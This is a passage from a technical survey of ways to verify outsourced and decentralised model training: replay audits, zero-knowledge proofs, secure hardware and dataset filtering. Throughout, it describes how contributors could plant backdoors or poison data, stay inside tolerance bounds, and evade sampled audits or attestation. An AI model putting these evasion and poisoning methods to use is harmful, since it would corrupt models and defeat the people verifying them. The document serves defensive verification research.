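Suppose Ben and Bea each train for 8,000 steps and publish fingerprints of 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart. Their fingerprints match up to step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200. Both re-run the 400 steps in between with a fingerprint every 20 steps, then re-run the 20 steps where the first mismatch appears with a fingerprint at every step. By repeating about 5% of the training, they narrow the dispute to one step.

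They then break that step into its individual operations, such as matrix multiplications, and fingerprint each one's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ. If they performed different operations, the customer's specification shows who was right. If they started from different inputs, a Merkle proof shows which input belonged to the agreed checkpoint or dataset, which would expose Ben if he had swapped a document. If only their outputs differ, the referee does that one calculation itself. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

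The referee is sure to accept the correct result if at least one contributor is honest. But if Ben and Bea are secretly the same person, that person can submit the same false result twice and no dispute will arise. This is a serious weakness where anyone can open a second account. Duplication also uses about 3.3 times the computation of an ordinary run if two contributors each take 67% longer. Srivastava and colleagues avoid routine duplication by having an auditor repeat the job only when a customer suspects something, but a customer may never notice a well-hidden backdoor.

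Arun and colleagues hoped to run the referee as a smart contract, but left that to future work because Ethereum's contracts have no built-in support for the arithmetic involved. Several of these researchers have since published *OPEN-1B: A Fully Auditable Training Run* (2026), which Xia and colleagues cite as a further development of repeatable training.

### Measuring honest differences

The alternative is to allow results to differ and measure how much honest ones vary. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a simple version in which the validator trains its own model, replays parts of that run and sets the tolerance a margin above the largest error it sees. It measures each error relative to the size of the update, much as Fang and colleagues had recommended, so smaller updates are allowed only smaller errors.

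Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, developed this approach into a full protocol for outsourced training. It uses optimistic verification, which means accepting work by default and checking a random sample. In terms of the earlier example, it works like this:

1. Ana publishes the whole job: the starting model, the data and their order, the settings, the random seeds, the number of steps and a boundary for acceptable differences. The blockchain stores Merkle roots of the model and data, and the smaller items in full.
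2. Ben trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals. Each saved state ends one interval and begins the next. The first must match Ana's starting model, and the last must match the model Ben delivers, so he has no gap in which to switch models. He commits to all of the states with one Merkle root.
3. A random number that nobody could have known before Ben's commitment, such as one from a later block, selects the intervals to audit. Each member of a committee of validators replays them from Ben's saved states.
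4. If a majority of the committee accepts the work, the contract pays Ben and returns his deposit. If any audited interval fails, he loses the payment and some or all of the deposit.

If a run has a million steps and Ben saves the state every 2,000 steps, there are 500 intervals, and a 5% audit covers 25 of them.

At the end of an interval, the validator runs the same batch of data through its own version of the model and Ben's, then compares the gradients. Su and colleagues chose gradients over weights because a small change in some weights matters far more than the same change in others. In the simplest case, the difference in gradient is the difference in weight multiplied by the curvature of the loss. A weight that is off by 0.001 changes the gradient by 0.1 where the curvature is 100, but only by 0.001 where it is 1.

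A single summary of these differences could still hide tampering. Suppose a model has 100 weights and honest rounding changes each one's gradient by 0.01. The usual measure of total distance, the square root of the sum of squares, is 0.1, the same as if tampering had changed only one gradient by 0.1. OVIG's validators therefore sort the differences and compare 23 points along the list, from the 1st percentile to the largest value, with the boundary. In this example, the largest difference is ten times the honest one, so the tampering stands out. The validators also repeat the comparison for differences relative to the size of each gradient.

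To set the boundary, someone trains honestly for a few intervals and replays them on different chips. They take the largest difference seen for each gradient value, calculate the percentiles and multiply them by three as a safety margin.

### What OVIG's tests found

Su and colleagues used ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They tested two language models (Qwen3-4B and BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5), generally checking only part of each model. Without the safety margin, a boundary calibrated on the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000. They then added the margin and reused boundaries on different data, chips and settings. The false-rejection rate averaged 0.055% and was highest, at 1.1%, when they applied a boundary calibrated on mathematics problems to general instructions.

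Those rates are for a single interval, and one rejected interval fails the whole job. At 1.1%, an honest contributor would fail a 25-interval audit about 24% of the time, if each interval carried the same independent risk. A network would therefore need to recalibrate the boundary for each new kind of data.

To test detection, Su and colleagues tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals in each of four ways: leaving out a tenth of a batch, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision, and altering the data. The validators' check caught every case and rejected no honest interval. For Qwen3-4B, they altered the data by changing only one token, which typically produced differences about 700 times the boundary. An audit of an interval would therefore probably catch a contributor who swapped whole documents in it.

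A harder test assumed a cheat who knows the boundary and stays just inside it. The cheat tried to change the model's answers on 100 examples where the model was already close to undecided. With no checks, this worked on 86% of the examples for Qwen3-4B, but within OVIG's boundary it worked on none. When the only check was a limit on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, it worked on all of them at intervals of 2,000 steps. The cheat had only 100 training steps, so the test doesn't show whether small permitted changes could add up over a million steps.

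Testing the finished model would probably have missed this kind of tampering. In a separate experiment, the manipulated image classifier misclassified all ten chosen targets, but its overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

Su and colleagues estimate that verification with a committee of five, a 5% audit and intervals of 2,000 steps would add 14.3% to the computation of an unverified run. With a 10% audit, it would add 28.4%. They modelled a million-step run using measurements from a 24.9-million-parameter part of Qwen3-4B, and left out one-time calibration. Saving every 2,000th state instead of every state cut storage about 2,000-fold, to roughly 50 gigabytes.

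### What OVIG takes for granted

The protocol assumes that most committee members are honest and replay the work as instructed. It also assumes that the boundary was set honestly, since a loose one would let cheating through. The committee is supposed to check how the boundary is calibrated, so a corrupt majority could both loosen it and approve the work. Whether validators have any reason to do the checking is a separate problem.

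The data must be public. That would suit a network that wanted outsiders to inspect its training data. But Su and colleagues mention healthcare and finance as fields that outsource training, and organizations in those fields often have data they can't publish. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead proposes running the replay inside protected hardware, again allowing for rounding differences.

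Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimiser's state, the running averages that training methods such as AdamW carry from one step to the next. Their cost estimate also uses a simpler method without these averages. This gap is important because developers usually train language models with AdamW or something similar.

### What a random audit can miss

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how much of the run they tampered with. With 500 intervals and a 5% audit, the chances that the audit includes at least one bad interval are:

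| Intervals tampered with | Chance of auditing at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 1 | 5% |

Random audits catch laziness well because a contributor has to skip a lot of work to save much money. They are less likely to catch sabotage, which can be brief. In Su and colleagues' experiment with the image classifier, manipulating 100 steps out of 10,000 was enough to change each target, and those steps would fit easily into one interval of 2,000. A 5% audit therefore deters a contributor who wants to plant a backdoor mainly through the threat of a large penalty.

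Validators could try to improve their odds by looking for suspicious steps. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by unusual changes in the loss and unusually large or small updates, then put most of the checks on the top 15%. In 7-billion-parameter runs, nine of 15 steps with a quadrupled learning rate landed in that group, but only one of 15 skipped updates did. The ranking cut audit time by 49% to 67% for the same chance of picking a tampered step when it worked, but made the audit 38% longer when it failed. The researchers also needed to know which steps were tampered with to work out how many checks to make, and a real validator wouldn't know that.

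Replaying a step also means replaying every step since the previous checkpoint. In a 100-step run with three planted faults, Xia and colleagues' random audit found a fault at the eighth step it checked, after replaying 34 steps in total. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

### Faithful training on harmful data

All of these methods protect a customer from a dishonest contributor. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, imagine an education start-up whose hired trainer slips misinformation into the model. But the customer may be the one who tries to break a safety requirement.

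Suppose Ana's 1,024 documents include instructions for building a weapon. If Ben trains on exactly those documents, Chen's replay matches and the contract pays. The replay correctly shows how the model was trained, but the model is still dangerous. Xia and colleagues exclude this case, which they call "committed-but-harmful data poisoning", from the intended scope of their audit. Replaying every step wouldn't help, because it would only reproduce the harmful training more completely.

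A contributor who left out dangerous data would probably lose only a little pay under Gauntlet, but under replay the omission would count as cheating. If Ben removed the weapon instructions, his results would no longer match the replay and he could lose his 300-token stake. Replay can detect a single changed token in the training data, but not whether the change was sabotage or a well-meant correction. A network that relied on replay would need to let contributors object to a job before starting it, or stop without losing their stake.

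A filtering rule needs evidence that Ben trained on the dataset he committed to, and replay supplies it. Checking the dataset then gives information about the model. But someone still has to examine the data, the filter and the settings before training, and the network has to refuse payment for any job that fails.

### Whole jobs and shared runs

Replay is easiest in the whole-job setting, where one contributor can keep a complete record and a customer can specify every detail in advance. The methods compare as follows:

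| Method | Works across different chips? | Largest model tested | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Yes, with a tolerance | ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) | Replay of selected stretches |
| Rounding logs | Yes, three types tested | GPT-2 (117 million) | Training 20–40% slower, plus a full repeat when a customer complains |
| Verde | Yes, one chip per contributor | Llama (8 billion, fine-tuning) | Training 67% slower on an A100 for the one-billion-parameter model, with at least two contributors |
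| ReplayAudit | No | Qwen2.5 (14 billion, fine-tuning) | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion parameters, plus replay |
| OVIG | Yes, ten types tested | Qwen3 (4 billion, partly trained) | 14.3% with a 5% audit |

None of these tests comes close to training a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch. Ralph is probably the most suitable existing network, because its contributors already have to run an official program with fixed data to claim a reward. Teutonic's contributors would first have to disclose their data and procedures.

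In a shared run, replay could check each contributor's share of the work, as Jia and colleagues originally suggested. In Covenant-72B's run, a validator with similar hardware could have replayed one contributor's 30 steps in about 20 minutes. That would have covered about 6% of the updates accepted in an average round. Anyone who had the updates could also check that the network had averaged them correctly. A measured boundary like OVIG's looks more practical here than exact replay, because contributors' hardware may differ and RepOps can't yet handle the eight chips each contributor used.

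Contributors could no longer choose their own data and settings. They would also have to commit to everything they carry over from one round to the next, including the changes that compression left out of earlier updates. Otherwise the validator couldn't reproduce what they sent.

Timing is harder to fix. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged updates in about 70 seconds, so a harmful update would be in the shared model long before a 20-minute replay could expose it. The network could slash the contributor afterwards, but it would still have to undo the later rounds or leave the damage in the model. Replaying those later rounds wouldn't reveal the problem. Xia and colleagues point out that honestly computed steps pass the check even if they start from a corrupted model.

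Runs that split the model's layers among contributors need a different kind of check, because each contributor passes intermediate results to the next. *SENTINEL* (2026) addresses this case using trainers the run's organisers control, and recommends stabilising the model in a controlled setting before letting the public join. An alternative caught every attack in its tests but halved the network's throughput.

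## Can cryptographic proofs or secure hardware verify training?

Replay needs honest validators who have the training data and suitable chips. Two other kinds of evidence would let Ben show that he trained correctly without anyone repeating his training. He could produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Or he could train inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement about which program it ran. Producing the proof takes far longer than the training itself. Signing a statement takes little computation, but the statement is only as reliable as the chip, which Ben owns.

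### What a proof of training establishes

Suppose Ben has committed to his starting weights, a batch of Ana's documents and the weights he reached after one training step. A zero-knowledge proof of that step shows that applying the agreed procedure to the starting weights and the batch gives the new weights. It covers the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions; the backward pass, which works out the corrections; and the update, which applies them. Chen can check the proof without seeing the weights or the documents.

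In principle, a smart contract could also check the proof, so it wouldn't have to rely on Chen to confirm that this procedure and these data produced these weights. The contract still couldn't check whether the data were safe, and outsiders couldn't inspect the data because the proof hides them.

Checking can take less work than the original calculation because a random test exposes most false results. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication. Suppose Ben multiplies two small matrices, A and B, and claims that the result is C (semicolons separate the rows):

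A = [1, 2; 3, 4]  B = [5, 6; 7, 8]  C = [19, 22; 43, 51]

The last entry should be 50. Chen picks a random column of numbers, r = [3; 2]. He multiplies it by B, which gives [27; 37], and then by A, which gives [101; 229]. If C were correct, multiplying r by C would give the same answer. It gives [101; 231], so Chen knows C is wrong. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the standard method of multiplying them takes a trillion multiplications, while this check takes 300 million.

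Most proof systems for large models use a related method called sumcheck, which works on numbers that Chen knows only through commitments. It reduces a claim about a sum of a million terms to about 20 rounds of random questions.

### Why proofs take so long

These checks need exact arithmetic. Training chips round their results, so the two routes in Chen's check could give slightly different answers even if Ben were honest. Most proof systems therefore convert the model's values to whole numbers and calculate in a finite field, a number system that wraps around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at 12.

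Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* why cryptographic proofs are slow to generate. Many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long, whereas AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The chip therefore has to split each multiplication into several smaller ones, and until very recently these systems did not use the chip's fastest units.

The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the software allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. It fitted on a single 80-gigabyte chip only because it processed one layer at a time. For exponentials and other functions that are not simple sums or products, the software instead looks up each result in a table fixed in advance and proves that the table contains it.

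Training is harder to prove than inference (running a finished model). Inference needs only a forward pass, but a training step also needs a backward pass, so its proof covers roughly three times as much arithmetic, plus the weight update.

### How long proofs take

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million parameters | Under a second |
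| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| zkLLM | Inference on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes |
| Sable | Inference on 4,096 tokens | 32 billion parameters | About 1.5 minutes |

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) gives the zkDL figure, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the Kaizen figure. The two are hard to compare because Kaizen's developers concentrated on combining the proofs of many steps, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. Liang and colleagues prove only how a finished model scores on a test, so their proof takes the same time however long the training lasted.

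The largest training proofs cover fine-tuning. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang et al., 2025) introduced a system, now called VeriLoRA, that proves the training of a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to a model. At 13 billion parameters, proving one training step took 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as running it. A job of 1,000 such steps would take about four minutes to run and 69 hours to prove.

Xia and colleagues, who include one of VeriLoRA's developers, reran VeriLoRA on longer texts. Proving one training step of a 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds, and checking a proof took 14% to 31% as long as producing it. Chen would therefore need at least 45 seconds to check a proof of a step that he could replay in less than a second. At present, such a proof would give him privacy and stronger evidence, but it wouldn't save him any work.

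A newer system may be faster. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs that link a fine-tuned model to a committed dataset and training program. Xia and colleagues list it at 17 to 31 seconds per step, with less than 0.2 seconds for checking, but they found no reported model size, so it's hard to tell how much of an improvement this is.

Inference proofs have improved quickly. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved inference with a 32-billion-parameter model in about 50 times the time needed to run the inference itself. Per parameter and token, this was at least 40 times faster than zkLLM (2024). Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a 400-billion-parameter model.

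Sable would have drawbacks for a token network. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge. One proof is about 140 megabytes and takes about 19 seconds to check on a processor core, far too much for an ordinary smart contract. Converting the model to whole numbers also changed its most likely token at about 14% of positions in a test text.

Training proofs may improve in the same way, but they still need to improve a lot. If full training carried VeriLoRA's thousandfold overhead, proving all of Covenant-72B's run would take about as much computation as training Grok 4. A network could instead require proofs for a random sample of steps. Proving one step in 10,000 would add about 10% to the run's computation, but if a contributor tampered with 100 steps, the sample would have only a 1% chance of including any of them.

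### A blueprint for frontier training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) gives the most detailed plan for proving much larger runs. The plan is meant for regulation and international agreements. It would let an auditor check a large developer's claims about a training run without learning the model's design.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the dataset, the initial weights and a precise description of one training step. The auditor then picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves one complete step on them, which ties the commitment to a real computation.

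During training, the developer's chips compute a Merkle root for six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The developer publishes these roots in a chain, so that nobody can alter an earlier one unnoticed. But a dishonest developer could still invent a consistent set of records for training that never happened. The auditor therefore installs a device on the cables between the machines to fingerprint their messages. Until such devices are available, network cards that sign their own records could serve as a less secure substitute.

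The auditor can later challenge any step. The developer then reloads the stored weights, repeats the step, and proves that a random sample of the numbers matches the published records and follows from the agreed operations. The proofs split each floating-point number into whole-number parts and check that the chip multiplied, added and rounded correctly, so they don't require a whole-number version of the model.

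Each multiplication and addition needs about 90 equations, so the auditor can check only a sample. If 1% of the entries in a matrix were wrong, 4,605 random checks would almost certainly find one:

chance of missing them all = 0.99^4,605 ≈ 10⁻²⁰

Small changes are much harder to find. One matrix in the paper's example, based on Llama 3.1 405B, has about 33.5 million entries. If 1,000 of them were wrong, the same sample would miss all of them about 87% of the time.

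The proofs can also include a running total, such as the computation used so far, and fail if it exceeds a limit the developer declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose similar checks on the content of the training data.

### Estimates and missing pieces

Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. They contrast this with an earlier estimate that proving training would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

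Most of the 2% to 10% overhead comes from making the arithmetic exactly repeatable. That part is based on measurements, but only from a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. When developers split individual layers across several chips, the available methods for making results repeatable reduce communication speed between the chips by 64% to 89%, and the blueprint relies on new software to avoid this.

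The estimate leaves out the proofs themselves. According to the paper, these would take a fraction of a percent of the training budget, assuming the auditor rarely asks for a full proof. At the paper's assumed proving speed, a full set of sampled checks on one step would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours.

The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which nobody has yet done for a language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. Their first target is a model with only a million parameters, and they accept that failure would force them to redesign the protocol.

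*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) applies a related approach to inference, proving random samples of a model's ordinary floating-point calculations. The method wrongly rejected none of about 3.8 million honest results on Nvidia's newer chips, but its default settings can accept a response when nearly half the computation is wrong. Those settings are enough to catch a company that secretly swaps in a smaller model, but not a contributor who makes a few harmful changes.

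The blueprint covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It excludes:

- mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few parts of the network and choose those parts as they run
- reinforcement learning, in which the model generates the material that it learns from
- training across several data centres, where different organisations may control the connections.

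It also has no independent record of the traffic between chips inside a single machine.

### Would the blueprint work on a permissionless network?

In a shared run like Covenant-72B's, every contributor is a separate site, so the blueprint's last exclusion applies. Nobody can install a trusted device at an anonymous contributor's site, and a network card that signs its own records would belong to the contributor. If Ben's whole job fits on one machine, there may be no cables between machines to monitor.

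Losing this outside witness is less serious for a token network than for a regulator. A regulator may want to know everything a cluster did, including any secret training. The network only needs to know how the weights it is paying for were produced, so it could require more proofs instead and refuse to pay for weights without them.

Varied hardware is a bigger obstacle, because somebody must write a separate set of equations by hand for each type of chip. A network that accepted only one type would turn away most of the people who contributed consumer graphics cards to a run like Pluralis-8B. Contributors would also need a lot of storage, because saving the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 144 gigabytes per step at two bytes per weight.

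The commitments and random challenges would transfer most easily, because OVIG's design already includes both.

### Signed statements from a chip

A trusted execution environment separates a program and its data from everything else on the computer, including the operating system. When the program loads, the chip takes a fingerprint of it. The chip can then sign a statement that contains the fingerprint, using a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. This process is called attestation.

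In Ben's case, the network would choose an official training program. The program would read the documents, confirm that they match Ana's Merkle root, train the model and compute a root for the finished weights. The signed statement would link the program, the data and the weights, and Chen could check it almost instantly. Ralph's contributors are supposed to supply this kind of evidence.

Large models train on graphics chips (GPUs), so the protection must cover them as well as the main processor. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs offer this through a feature called confidential computing. The processor and GPU encrypt the data that pass between them, and the GPU signs a statement about its own software and settings. The training runs normally, so most of the overhead comes from encrypting data on the way in and out. Xia and colleagues describe trusted execution environments as fast, but note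 that users must trust the manufacturer and the design of the protected area.

Token networks already use secure hardware to check inference. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which operators put up stake, run a model on a specified type of GPU and publish encrypted results. If someone disputes a result, a committee of validators repeats the calculation inside secure hardware. The operator loses stake unless enough of the committee, for example two-thirds, gets exactly the same output.

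EigenAI uses the protected hardware mainly to keep customers' requests private. Validators must assemble a secret key inside it to decrypt a disputed request, so one compromised machine could expose that key. Even then, the vote gives the network some protection against false verdicts. A network that paid Ben based only on his chip's signature would not have that protection.

Liu and Sharma replace the special hardware with software. Their system records a fingerprint of the weights, data and optimiser at every update, and replays a random sample of updates. A disguised program on the trainer's own computer signs the records. Training a 2-billion-parameter model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. But the fast version assumes the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate the signing program. Researchers who want to certify their results may have little reason to try, but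 a contributor who could earn tokens with false records would have one.

### When the contributor owns the machine

Attestation requires trusting a chip company instead of Ben. Song points out that users must rely on the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaking secrets. This is awkward for a network designed to have no central authority. Attestation also limits who can take part, because ordinary consumer graphics cards don't support confidential computing.

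Researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated the protections of several trusted execution environments. Intel and AMD have responded that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where guards and locked doors keep attackers away from the hardware and the owner has a reputation to lose. On a permissionless network, however, the person with the strongest motive to cheat may keep the machine at home and can tamper with it for as long as he likes.

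One successful attack could also do widespread damage. If Ben extracted a signing key, he could produce valid statements for training that never happened, possibly under many account names. The manufacturer could revoke the key, but only after somebody noticed.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware for enforcing AI rules doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. It compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. A network of anonymous contributors has no inspectors to send and may not know where the machines are. The network could accept only machines in data centres that an outside company inspects, but then it would no longer be open to everyone.

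A more practical option is to combine attestation with replay. The network would require a signed statement for every job and replay a random sample of the work on other machines. A contributor with a stolen key could still forge statements, but would risk losing stake if a replay gave a different result.

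## Can payment depend on dataset filtering?

If replay or signed statements can show which data Ben used, a network could withhold payment for training on data that fail a filter. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list such a rule among the promises their zero-knowledge blueprint could enforce. The developer promises that a public classifier, which scores each document for dangerous content, would flag less than a fixed share of the dataset.

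For Ana's job, the rule could work like this:

1. Before training, Ana commits to her dataset with a Merkle root. She also commits to the exact version of the classifier, the score at which it flags a document, and the largest share it may flag.
2. A random number that nobody could have known beforehand picks the documents to check.
3. Ana reveals those documents, with proofs that they belong to the dataset, and validators run the classifier on them.
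4. If the flagged share is low enough, Ben starts training. The contract pays him only if there is evidence that he used this dataset.

In the blueprint, the developer proves the classifier's results cryptographically instead of revealing documents. Either way, the check should come before training, so Ben doesn't lose his fee or his stake because of Ana's data.

### How many documents to check

A sample only gives an estimate of the flagged share. The blueprint relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far off the estimate can be. If validators check n documents, the chance that the true share exceeds the sampled share by ε or more is at most

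e^(−2nε²)

Suppose the network wants the estimate to be within 0.1 percentage points (ε = 0.001), with at most a one-in-a-million chance of error:

n = ln(1,000,000) / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 6.9 million documents

The formula doesn't include the dataset's size, so the same sample size would work for a billion documents or a trillion. If the limit were 0.5%, the network would accept a dataset when the classifier flagged less than 0.4% of the sample. But in a dataset of a billion documents, a 0.5% limit would allow up to five million that the classifier would flag as dangerous.

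A stricter rule needs a much smaller sample. If Ana has run the classifier on everything and deleted whatever it flagged, no flagged documents should remain, and finding even one proves that she didn't do it. To find at least one bad document when a share f of the dataset is bad, with a chance τ of missing them all, validators need about

n = ln(1/τ) / f

With f = 0.1% and τ at one in a million, that is about 13,800 documents, 500 times fewer than before. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it must hold for any flagged share, including shares near one half, where samples vary most. The network would need to ignore scores very close to the cutoff, since rounding differences between chips could push a borderline document's score over it.

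If the data are public, validators may be able to repeat all the filtering instead of checking a sample. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter whose classifier used about 0.83% of the computation needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. Filtering work grows with the amount of text, while training work grows with both the amount of text and the size of the model, so for a model as large as Covenant-72B, the same filter would take only about 0.08% of the training computation.

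### Does filtering make a model safer?

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model trained without text about dangerous biology would still lack that knowledge after someone later trained it on the subject. They trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM, the web collection that also supplied nearly all of Covenant-72B's data.

Their strict filter removed any document that contained two or more terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. This cut 8.42% of the main dataset and 9.36% of a smaller, richer one used at the end of training. A milder version sent the suspect documents in the smaller dataset to a classifier, which restored nearly half of them.

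The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about risky biology when they had to judge each answer separately. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Filtering withstood this far better than safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

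This property is valuable for a permissionless network because every contributor to a shared run holds a copy of the weights and can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Teaching a model something it never learned is harder, because the attacker has to find good material on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues note that the questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to make, but they concede that 10,000 steps is not very many for a determined attacker.

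A filtered model could still answer a question when given the relevant passage, so filtering would not stop a model with a search tool from using dangerous information. A second safeguard helped with this, but no tested combination held up when the model was both trained further and given the passage. The questions were also harmless stand-ins for real weapons knowledge, and the models were small and had no chat training.

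Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Teams led by Maini and Li removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that models trained on the rest were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a few documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests can emerge without any particular document. A payment rule based on filtering would therefore suit a requirement like "no virology methods" better than "no toxic behaviour".

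Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a newer alternative that confines dangerous knowledge to some of a model's parameters so that developers can remove it after training. A network using this method would have to verify the removal, because the dataset would still fail the filter.

### When a few documents are enough

A rule about the flagged share makes sense only if a little bad data does only a little harm. This is a reasonable assumption for general knowledge of a subject, but not for deliberate poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

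The backdoors only made the models do simple things, such as produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that usually follows. Further training on clean data weakened them. Still, the result means a network can't rely on a large dataset to dilute the poison.

If a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 bad ones, f is 0.000025%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, validators must check

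n = ln(20) / 0.00000025 ≈ 12 million documents

That is only 1.2% of the dataset, so the check is practical. But a dataset that should fail still has a 5% chance of passing. If failing were free, Ana could keep submitting similar datasets and expect one to pass after about 20 attempts. The network would need to charge for each failure, for example by taking a deposit.

The arithmetic also assumes that the classifier recognises every bad document it checks. If it recognises only half of them, validators need to check 24 million documents. If it recognises none, they could check all one billion and find nothing. A classifier is quite likely to miss poisoned documents entirely, because one built to detect dangerous biology would not normally flag a document about something else.

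Some data may be impossible to judge one document at a time. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting data. A network would therefore have to check the complete dataset for each job, because two datasets that passed separately might not be safe together.

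### A clean dataset is not a clean run

Even a perfect classifier would only tell the network about the documents that Ana committed to. Before it pays for a filtered model, the network needs evidence for three different claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The committed dataset is clean | Validators run the classifier on some or all of it | The classifier fails to recognise harmful documents |
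| Ben trained on that dataset | Tests of what the model remembers, or replay | Ben skips a few documents |
| Ben trained on nothing else | Replay | Ben adds a few documents in a part of the run that nobody replays |

Skipping documents saves Ben some computation but rarely makes the model dangerous. Adding documents can make it dangerous, so a safety rule depends mostly on the claim that Ben trained on nothing outside the filtered dataset. That claim is also the hardest to check. If Ana supplies a partly trained model, the claim must also cover all the data that model was already trained on.

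### Testing what a model remembers

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) studies how to check a trainer's account of its data without repeating much of the training, a problem it calls proof-of-training-data. As in proof-of-learning, the trainer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints.

Their main test relies on the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. For each document, the validator calculates a memorisation score:

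memorisation = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document

Suppose that at one checkpoint the model's loss is 3.20 both on a certain document and on documents it has never trained on, so the document's score is zero. At the next checkpoint, the loss is 3.05 on the document and 3.18 on the others, so the score rises to 0.13. If many of the documents Ben lists for that interval show such a rise, he probably used them. Gauntlet's assigned-data test is based on a similar idea.

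The validator can also estimate how many documents Ben left out, because a skipped document behaves like a held-out one. The validator first finds the jump size that 10% of held-out documents fall below. If Ben had skipped every document on his list, about 10% of them would fall below it too. If only 2% do, he skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of the list. In experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, this test could distinguish honest training from training that left out a small part of the data.

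Choi and colleagues' method also stops the trainer from making up a more acceptable dataset after training. The fingerprints of all the documents, together with a number the trainer picks, determine the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one document would produce a completely different order, which would no longer match what the model had memorized at each checkpoint.

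These tests take only about 1.3% of the computation used for training when the validator looks at 1% of the documents. But they can't reveal extra data, because a validator can't test the model's memory of documents she doesn't know about. To demonstrate this, the researchers added data to one of the 18 intervals of a GPT-2 run. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, whether they added 50% more web text or 5% computer code.

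Other signs did reveal the extra data. The weights had moved further than usual in that interval, and the researchers got a different result when they repeated the training without the additions. However, a trainer could avoid this larger movement by leaving out as much declared data as he added. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that modest additions to a few intervals would escape detection, and that their method "cannot yet detect copyright violations or spot inserted backdoors". The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody can commit in advance to data the model hasn't generated yet.

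### Ruling out extra data

Later work has relied more on replay. Su and colleagues tried the attack that OVIG had withstood on three earlier methods, including the memorisation tests. The attack got past each of them in at least one setting.

Replay is useful because it tests for both omitted and added documents. If the declared documents fully account for the change in the weights, little else could have contributed to it. But this applies only to the intervals that validators replay, and a 5% audit would usually miss extra documents that Ben put into a single interval. Su and colleagues also say that OVIG isn't meant to detect every deviation, only those that visibly change the gradients.

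Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues work out the odds for larger additions. If a developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, spread evenly over the run, and an auditor checks the inputs at Q random points, the chance of catching the developer is

1 − α^(−Q)

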